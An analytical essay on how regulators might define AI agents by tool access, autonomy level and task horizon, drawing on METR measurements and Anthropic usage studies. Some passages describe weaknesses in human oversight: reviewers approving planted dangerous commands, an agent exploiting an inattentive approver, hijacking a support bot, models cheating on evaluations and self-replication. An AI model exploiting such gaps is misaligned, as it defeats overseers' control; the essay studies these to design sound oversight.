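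One general-purpose tool can replace many specific ones, which is a problem for a criterion based on a list of tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login details, or by running code with an access token. A list that named only file-storage tools would miss the last two routes. Stein surveyed 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and found that those giving access to open-ended environments, such as a web browser, made up 14 percent of the tools but 45 percent of downloads. The list would therefore have to include browsers, shells and code execution, but it would then also cover a harmless code tool in a sandbox with no network connection.

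Grading tool access by what the tools can change avoids this problem. NIST's version combines three levels of permission (read only, constrained write and write) with two kinds of environment (trusted and untrusted). A research assistant that only reads the open web has read-only access in an untrusted environment, while a system that controls a whole computer may have full write access in the same kind of environment.

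Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a scale of "efficacy" from 0 to 5. A system that can only observe scores 0. Otherwise the score depends on how much the system can change and whether its environment is simulated, "mediated" (it affects the world only through people) or physical. In a simulation, minor powers score 1 and comprehensive control scores 3. In a physical environment, they score 3 and 5. They offer the scale as a heuristic, and it would need work before a regulator could use it. For example, a program that sends a bank transfer on its own is not in a simulation, needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object, so it fits none of the three environments well.

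The grade should also depend on whether somebody can undo a change. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk, along with the scope of its actions and its autonomy. But reversibility depends only partly on the tool. A deleted file is recoverable if the company keeps backups, and a mistaken payment may be recoverable if the recipient cooperates. A rule would have to specify who must be able to undo the change and how quickly. The inspector would have to check backups and payment terms as well as the tools.

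Graded criteria also leave more room for disagreement. Stein used a Claude model to classify tools and had people with advanced degrees in machine learning check samples. These reviewers agreed with the model 81 percent of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, but only 72 percent of the time on whether it was narrow or general-purpose. Inspectors who can see a system's actual permissions should do better than people reading published descriptions, but distinguishing reading from acting still looks like a safer basis for a penalty than judging how general a tool is.

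### A customer-service system

Suppose a shop has a chatbot that only writes replies. The shop adds a search of its public help pages, then a function that refunds up to £50 without approval, and finally a shell on its main server. Suppose also that the named list contains payments and shells, and that the grading has four levels:

- 0: the system can change nothing;
- 1: the shop can undo any change by itself;
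- 2: the system can make limited changes that the shop cannot undo by itself;
- 3: the system can make such changes without any effective limit.

| What the system has | Any tool | Named list | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Not covered | Not covered | 0 |
| Search added | Covered | Not covered | 0 |
| Refunds added | Covered | Covered | 2 |
| Shell added | Covered | Covered | 3 |

The any-tool criterion applies to the shop's chatbot as soon as it can search, and makes no distinction between that and having shell access. The named list applies once the chatbot can pay out the shop's money. If tool access is graded, a regulator could require a basic test at grade 2 and a thorough one at grade 3.

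A system's grade depends on details that aren't in the names of its tools. Even with a limit of £50 per refund, a thousand fraudulent refunds would cost the shop £50,000, so the system belongs at grade 2 only if there is also a daily limit. Conversely, a shell that can only read one folder and has no network connection would not raise the grade, although the named list would still cover it.

The grading also leaves out privacy harms. If the search covered customers' order histories instead of public help pages, the system would still be at grade 0 because it would change nothing, yet it might give a customer's address to a stranger, which nobody can undo. A drafter who cares about privacy would have to grade access to confidential information separately. Michael and Roesner also warn that one user may turn a customer-service agent against others, and cite a report that hackers used Meta's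 AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. The named list in this example would not cover a support bot that could change account details but had no access to payments or a shell.

### Strengths and unintended errors

An inspector can apply any of these criteria before a system goes into use, without predicting how the model will behave. Tool access is also closely tied to the means of harm. Stein argues that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, but that its tools determine whether this tendency leads to harmful actions. A workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly contrasts a chatbot that advises a hacker with a system that carries out the intrusion. A company can also reduce its duties by removing a permission it doesn't need, which makes the system safer.

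A tool criterion can give wrong results even when nobody is trying to avoid it, partly because users add tools after release. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products they studied supported MCP, which lets users connect new tools, so a product that could only read data when an inspector checked it may be able to send payments a week later. The tools that people install have also changed. Stein estimates that action tools rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. These figures come from download counts, which were available for about a fifth of MCP servers (the programs that supply the tools) and don't show whether anyone used the tools after downloading them.

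A regulator could grade each product by the most powerful set-up that users can easily create, but most products that support MCP would then get a high grade. The alternative is to repeat the check whenever the tools change. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes how a well-run organisation can do this by keeping a central registry and letting no agent use a tool that isn't in it, but nobody keeps such a registry for a consumer who connects an agent to her own bank account.

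Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cause a similar problem earlier in the chain. The developer releases a model without tools, and somebody else supplies them, as in Osmond and Jego's example of a deployer who connects such a model to a live database. Inspecting the developer would not reveal that connection. Anthropic runs its models on its own service and still could not tell whether financial trades that Claude ordered through customers' systems took place. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't even receive the requests. A tool criterion therefore has to apply to the finished system, and the duties have to fall at least partly on whoever assembled it.

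A list of functions is incomplete for any model that can write its own programs. If a system can run code and has a key to the company's email service, it can write a program that sends email, even if its configuration file lists no email function. AI already helps write many published tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026. People may have directed most of that work, but Stein expects that agents may also make tools for a single task, which would never appear in a public collection. For systems that can run code, credentials and network settings are better evidence of what the system can do than the list of functions.

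Finally, a system without tools can give a dangerous answer that a person acts on. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm this way, for example when somebody runs malicious code that a model wrote. None of the three tool criteria covers such a chatbot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale could, because a system that affects the world only through people can score as high as 4. But to assign that score, an inspector would have to judge how far people are likely to follow the system's advice, which a configuration file would not show.

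## Autonomy level as a criterion

An autonomy level grades how much a system does without a person directing or approving it. A list of the system's tools does not show who decides when to use them. If a shop gives its customer-service system a refund function, the configuration file may look the same whether a manager approves every refund or none, but the autonomy level would differ. *Lost in Definition*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares leading companies' definitions of AI agents and finds that autonomy is the only feature they all require. The companies still disagree about what counts as autonomous. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, for instance, while the consultancy McKinsey describes them as rudimentary agents.

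### Three things called autonomy

People use "autonomy" for what a system could do alone, what its design allows, and what its users let it do. Suppose two branches of a shop run the same system, which in tests settles 95 out of 100 complaints correctly without help. The software asks a manager to approve each refund, but the manager can turn that step off. One manager leaves it on, and the other turns it off in the first week. The system has the same capability and design in both branches, but only the second branch lets it pay refunds on its own.

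An inspector would measure capability with tests, read the design from the settings, and learn about use from logs, which exist only once people use the system. If a rule just says "autonomy", she won't know which of these to assess, and the results can differ widely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but is highly autonomous because it runs continuously in the background without supervision. A capable agent with many tools has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action.

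### Grading by the user's role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers have designed it to operate without user involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the user's role. Their running example keeps the model, tools, computer and user request the same at every level. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

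- Level 1, operator: The user plans the work, and the agent helps when she calls on it. It may suggest search terms or offer to summarise a report, but it doesn't act on its suggestions until she approves them.
- Level 2, collaborator: The user and the agent share the planning and the work. She edits its draft plan, gives it the reading and keeps the data analysis for herself. She can take over its tasks at any time.
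- Level 3, consultant: The agent leads and asks for her views, for example on which literature to explore further. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, approver: The agent contacts her only when it cannot continue without her, because it needs a password, say, or has reached an action that requires her approval. It shows her its plan but does not ask for comments.
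- Level 5, observer: The agent does the research and writes the report alone. She can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

An inspector could check much of this by looking at the controls, such as whether the user can edit the plan or take over a task. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is less clear because it depends on how the agent words its questions. At level 3, the agent may ask what the user wants from the report, whereas at level 4 it proposes a bullet-pointed document and asks the user to confirm.

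One product can also span several levels. When Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to 30 products, they found that ChatGPT's single interface ranged from level 1, when answering questions, to level 4, when acting on websites. Business platforms were typically at level 1 or 2 while a customer was designing an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, starting work whenever an email arrived or a database changed. A rule would therefore have to grade each mode separately or use the highest level a customer can select.

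Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew the certificate when they changed the agent's tools or environment. To find the level, testers would run the agent without a user's help, then add help until it reached a set success rate. This test measures competence as well as design. An agent that often failed but rarely asked for anything would need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low level, even though in real use it would carry on despite its mistakes.

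### Grading by tasks and oversight

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of agency and grade it from A.0 to A.5. The "principal" in their scale is usually a person or group but can be another AI system.

- A.0, no autonomy: The system can act only as the principal dictates.
- A.1, restricted: It can do a single task automatically. All other tasks take place under the principal's direct oversight.
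- A.2, partial: It can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time.
- A.3, intermediate: It can do most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions.
- A.4, high: It can do all tasks independently in certain circumstances. Outside those circumstances the principal oversees it.
- A.5, full: It can do all tasks without oversight or control.

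This scale combines how many tasks a system can do with how closely people supervise it, but the two don't necessarily increase together. A program that only sends payments, without supervision, automates a single task and so seems to belong at A.1, but Feng and colleagues would put it at level 5 if its user could only observe it. "All tasks" is also hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because nobody has a complete list of what people might ask it to do.

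Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited, and it is robustly aligned. Feng and colleagues also think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments and for work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

The numbers on different scales do not correspond. Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to Feng's level 2, although "input for critical decisions" sounds closer to level 3 or 4. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review that compares several scales, includes one from 2023 on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a "collaborator" at level 2 and a "consultant" at level 3. The review also reports that fully autonomous agents are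 not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place some products at level 5. Both can be right, because A.5 requires a system to do every task alone, and level 5 requires only that the user cannot intervene in the current task. A law that referred to "level 3" would have to define it.

### What the driving levels grade

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from the best-known autonomy scale, which is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, but the user must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system is also limited to certain conditions, but it needs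 nobody to take over because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system does not have that limit.

These levels describe how driving is divided between person and machine, not how well either drives. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" can steer a car along nearly all roads, which is much harder, but it is at Level 2 because the driver must supervise it. SAE International therefore calls its levels nominal, not ordinal, meaning that the numbers name different arrangements without ranking them. It adds that nobody should conclude from a feature's level that the feature is unsafe.

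Stricter controls for more autonomous AI agents are reasonable when everything else is equal, but it often isn't. People who grade agents still tend to treat autonomy levels as a ranking of how much control is needed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates agents that companies build for internal use, adopts Feng's five levels, with stricter controls at each higher one. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use agents, a Claude model scored tool calls from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. A testing duty triggered by autonomy alone would therefore apply to the reminders before the chemical handling.

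SAE International also states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". No set of tests can conclusively verify a level, because the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what role the user should play. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on, who is still the driver even though she is neglecting the job. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation told manufacturers to determine their own systems' levels. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that the road safety regulator would review their choices and tell them if it disagreed, which gave it some check on manufacturers that chose a convenient level.

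When an autonomy level is assigned by design, people can know before a product goes on sale who is supposed to do what. This helps allocate responsibility after an accident. The level is less useful for determining how much supervision a system actually gets, since it would stay the same even if most users neglected their role.

### Autonomy in use

Anthropic's study measured that supervision in Claude Code by timing each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question, or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it. Users may have come to trust the product more or given it more ambitious work.

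Claude Code at that time required users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and those with 750 sessions used it more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, and many interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

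Turn duration would be a poor threshold for a rule. Anthropic points out that turns get shorter when a model works faster or divides a job among several agents, though neither means closer supervision. A system can delete a database in well under a minute, but a 30-minute threshold would have excluded more than 99.9% of turns in October 2025.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' systems. The figure was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones. These figures may be too high, because the Claude model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. They could also miss some involvement, because Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the work afterwards.

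Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. Typical novice sessions had about five actions per prompt, while expert sessions had about twelve. Because the same product does more on its own for an expert than for a beginner, a single autonomy level for the product can't capture this difference. The study leaves out non-interactive use, a substantial share of the total, in which people are presumably least involved.

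Both studies cover one company's customers, and Claude Code users are mostly writing software, which is unusually easy to test and review. Anthropic concludes from the earlier study that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how autonomous a system is in practice, so tests before release cannot fully establish it. A developer knows before launch whether users can turn approvals off, but not how many will. A duty to test before release would therefore work better if it were based on the highest autonomy level the settings allow, while a duty to monitor could be based on the level users choose.

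### What an approval is worth

A rule about systems that act "without a person's approval" uses approval as a sign of control, which is reliable only if the reviewer has time to check each action properly. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a proper review of each takes one minute, an hour of its work needs 3 hours 20 minutes of review. If the agent waits for each answer, that hour's work takes 4 hours 20 minutes. If the reviewer tries to keep up instead, she can either spend 18 seconds on each action or review 60 properly and approve the other 140 without review, so her approval does not give her control over what the agent does.

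One reviewer can keep pace only if the approvals requested each hour take no more than an hour in total to review. Developers can meet this condition by requiring fewer approvals. If only 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' systems, 200 actions would include one or two that need a careful look. But something has to pick those out, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. They also worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit an approver who has stopped paying attention.

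Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This proves little by itself, because most of the requests were probably harmless. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

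Anthropic published these results to justify making that classifier the default in place of manual approval. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers who were. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with repeated requests wearing out people's attention. Users seem to examine plans more closely, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presented, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may have been matters of preference, but they suggest that approving one plan can give a person more control than approving fifty single commands.

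The change of default also shows what can go wrong with a criterion based on approval. In August 2026 Claude Code went from asking a person about each action to letting a classifier decide, so a rule about actions without a person's approval would have begun to cover its default setting. Yet Anthropic's evidence suggests that the change made the product safer. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those using the classifier. (This was not a controlled comparison, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.)

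A regulator could instead ask for evidence that approval works, such as logs of how many requests each reviewer handled per hour and how quickly she answered them. The company could also plant dangerous requests, as the researchers did, and count the approval step as a safeguard only if reviewers caught, say, nine in ten. Gathering this evidence takes more work than checking a setting, but it tests the control that the setting is supposed to provide.

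Anthropic advises policymakers not to require approval of every action and to consider whether people are in a position to monitor a system and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the arithmetic supports it on this point. However, "in a position to intervene" is a standard rather than a rule, so a regulator would need to add tests like these.

### Position and authority in a workflow

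Even a careful reviewer can only judge what a system puts in front of her. CSIS, whose main concern is military use, therefore proposes classifying systems by their relations to the people and institutions around them. Its classification has six questions:

- Where does the system sit in the organisation's decision-making? It may generate options, route information or execute decisions.
- What can it start by itself, and what needs a person's approval?
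- Does it work in a team with people, with other agents, or both?
- Who is responsible when it acts?
- How do design and workflow choices made at different times shape its outputs?
- Which human routines does it disrupt, and how?

Sellers would describe their systems in these terms on a "capability sheet", which the buyer would use to plan its tests. A system with high autonomy and access to critical systems would face realistic scenarios and deliberate attacks, while an advisory tool might get a lighter evaluation.

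The classification can identify risks that tool access and autonomy levels miss. For example, a system that drafts three courses of action for a military staff would score low on both criteria because it can only read documents and officers make every decision. But if the officers are short of time and always choose one of the three, the system determines which options they consider. CSIS warns that a planning assistant could reduce debate in this way and leave it unclear whether the staff or the system is responsible for a bad plan.

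This relevance makes the classification harder to check. An inspector could settle most of the question about authority by reading account permissions and written orders. A contract may name the person responsible, but it won't show whether she has the time or power to stop the system. To find out which routines have changed, an inspector would have to observe or interview staff before and after the system arrived, and two inspectors might well reach different conclusions. Most of the answers depend on the buyer, so the seller cannot give them in advance, and they may change whenever the buyer reorganises an office.

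CSIS leaves it to NIST, the Defense Department and the White House budget office to define the exact categories. Its advice on testing distinguishes "high-autonomy" from "low-autonomy" systems, so those agencies would still need some kind of autonomy scale.

The full set of questions suits a large buyer such as the Defense Department, which can demand answers from sellers and order its own staff to cooperate. It suits a law with penalties less well, because thousands of companies would have to apply it to themselves. A legislator could still use the questions about position and authority to define which actions, such as starting payments without approval, trigger a legal duty, and put the remaining questions in the assessment that the duty requires.

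## Task length as a criterion

A definition of "agent" could also use task length as a criterion, for instance by covering systems that do "long-horizon" work. That phrase has at least three meanings. A system's task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its running time is how long it works without anyone stepping in. Its planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when choosing what to do.

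A system's running time, the time a person would need for the same task, and how far ahead the system plans can differ greatly. A program that checks a shop's prices every hour for a year runs for a year, but each check would take a person a minute, and the program does no planning. A programming agent may finish in an hour what would take a programmer all day. A chatbot can take a minute to draft a pension plan that covers the next thirty years.

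An inspector can read a system's running time from logs, but she has to test the system to find its task horizon. The planning horizon is the hardest to establish, because she would have to infer from the system's plans and behaviour which future effects influenced its choices. A drafter who writes "long-horizon" therefore has to say which of the three she means. Running time suits a duty to supervise, since it limits how long a mistake can go unnoticed. The task horizon suits a duty to test a system's capabilities, and the planning horizon matters mainly to people who worry about systems that pursue distant goals.

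People often confuse the first two meanings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of task horizons on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The page explains that a horizon indicates task difficulty, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, gives the same warning before using METR's figures.

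### How METR measures a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. They assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight.

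For METR, a task has to be one coherent piece of work. It would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Kwa and colleagues then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

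Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, using a scaffold that gave it tools. Some tasks produced a score instead of a plain pass or fail, so the researchers set a pass mark that reflected human performance. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's successes and failures. Written with logarithms to base 2, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

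Here t is the task length, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from eight to sixteen. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

Suppose a system has h = 8 hours and b = 0.7. A four-hour task is one doubling below the 50% horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−0.7)), or about 67%. A 16-hour task is one doubling above it, so the chance is about 33%. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so b times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore about two doublings below eight hours, or about two hours. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about five minutes.

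A law that covered "systems able to complete an eight-hour task" would therefore need to specify a success rate. The right rate depends on the risk the law addresses. A customer who relies on a system's work needs it to succeed nearly every time, but a criminal may accept a much lower rate. The system in the example would complete a 32-hour task about one time in five, which could be enough for someone who loses little by failing.

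However, trying again helps less than these numbers suggest because the failures are not independent. METR examined the performance of an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

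### From two seconds to a working week

In the original study, the 50% horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for its o3 (2025). Across the leading models of those years, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate but were four to six times shorter.

Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed attempts. A version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures. The later o1 model did this in only 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in 16. This is some evidence that a longer horizon reflects the ability to notice mistakes and recover from them, which long projects require.

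METR revised its measurements in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Human testers had completed only five of those 31, and the other times were estimates. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out shortly after the revision. (Cotra works at METR.)

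| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Suppose a law set the threshold at eight hours. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is below eight hours and the estimate for Opus 4.6 is above it, but the interval around each estimate includes eight hours, so nobody could be confident which side of the threshold either model was on. The law would cover neither model if the regulator had to prove that the whole interval was above the threshold, and both if the developer had to prove that it was below. The drafter would have to choose between these rules, and that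 choice would matter more than whether the threshold was seven hours or nine.

Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the set contains few very long tasks and their lengths are more often guesses than measurements. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* therefore excludes any model measured above 16 hours when fitting a trend.

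METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is third-hand and has no uncertainty interval, so it gives only a rough idea of the current level.

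The same update reported much weaker results on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon therefore applies to work that somebody can check against clear criteria, and a legal definition that referred just to "tasks" would suggest something much broader.

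### What moves the number

The choice of tasks has a large effect on a model's measured horizon. When METR changed its task set and testing software in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although the models were the same. METR attributes most of such changes to the tasks and to chance. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours long, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours long, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

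*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a more extreme case, using a different set of tasks that the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The first estimate of the model's time horizon was 150 minutes. Because the set had few long tasks, the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks of between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They had good reason to try this, but a company whose legal duties began at one hour would certainly dispute which estimate to use, since only the first is above that threshold.

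The human times are uncertain too, because they depend on how well the person knows the project. METR's testers are skilled but new to each project, like a new employee or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on a few of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer between about 27 minutes and an hour and a half. "The time a skilled person needs" is therefore too vague for a statute unless it specifies how well that person knows the project.

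ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. If the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as testers typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

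Measuring human completion times more reliably would be expensive. Suppose METR wanted three successful human times for each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours. About half of the attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded, so METR would need about six attempts per task. If each attempt took the full 40 hours, the total would be 7,200 hours of skilled work, nearly three times as much as the whole original study. By the time the testers finished, these tasks might be too short to measure the leading models.

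Statistical choices matter as well. In a note on its modelling, METR (2026) explained that a model's results on very easy tasks strongly affect the shape of the logistic curve, which tends to make 50% horizons too long and 80% horizons too short. Correcting an error in the fitting method lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, according to METR. (The January figures in the table predate this correction.)

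Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. They reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legal threshold of ten minutes would be particularly arbitrary, because models on either side of it could have almost the same ability.

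The scaffold can also change the result. When METR ran the original tasks on new testing software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of this was chance, since only o3's and GPT-4o's scores changed by a statistically significant amount. Three models that METR ran on the new tasks also had nearly the same horizons with either software. But both set-ups came from people trying to get good results, and a model with no way to run code would fail most of METR's longer tasks, however capable it was.

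METR puts considerable effort into drawing out what a model can do. It tries the model on a separate group of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set and checks whether it had enough computing budget. Staff also look for runs in which the model passed by cheating. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold would have no reason to make this effort, so a rule would need to specify the scaffold, the computing budget and who runs the test.

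### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Even a precise time horizon for software tasks would not apply to work in general. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also observes that how long a task takes a person does not always match how hard it is for AI. Models may struggle with simple spatial reasoning that takes a person seconds, yet quickly do some things that would take a person an extremely long time.

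Companies' own data show that agents' success rates vary widely by kind of task, which a single number for "research" hides. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that they succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

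*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do on real projects. Naam converted the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities into METR-style horizons and compared these with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion is indirect, and critics have questioned both the index and the effect of impossible tasks on the comparison, but the gap is large enough that some of it is probably real. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

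For a safety rule, though, poor results on ordinary office work are only partly reassuring. Someone breaking into a computer network often gets clear feedback on whether each step worked, which makes the job more like METR's tasks than like managing a team. A regulator concerned with cyberattacks might reasonably care more about the benchmark horizon, while one concerned with agents that run a department would want tests of that work.

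### Use in a rule and in research

Task length can distinguish between systems that have the same tool access and autonomy level. If GPT-2 and a current model were given the same shell and neither needed approval to act, an inspector would record the same tools and autonomy. Yet the current model might build a working program, while GPT-2 would lose track of the task within seconds. Dangers that involve many dependent steps, such as a system copying itself to other computers and staying there, require the ability to carry out long tasks.

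But the horizon is measured for a particular model and scaffold, not for a product in use. If the shop's customer-service system runs on a model with a week-long horizon for software tasks, that is little evidence of how well the system handles complaints. Removing the system's shell access or limiting daily refunds would make the product safer without changing the model's published horizon. The horizon also doesn't distinguish between aims, since repairing a hospital's database and encrypting it for ransom might each take an expert eight hours.

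Some harmful actions, such as deleting a database or sending a large payment, take a person under a minute. A definition of "agent" that required the ability to complete long tasks would therefore exclude a weak model with access to a bank account. If that ability were sufficient, the definition would cover a model that had never had tools outside a testing laboratory.

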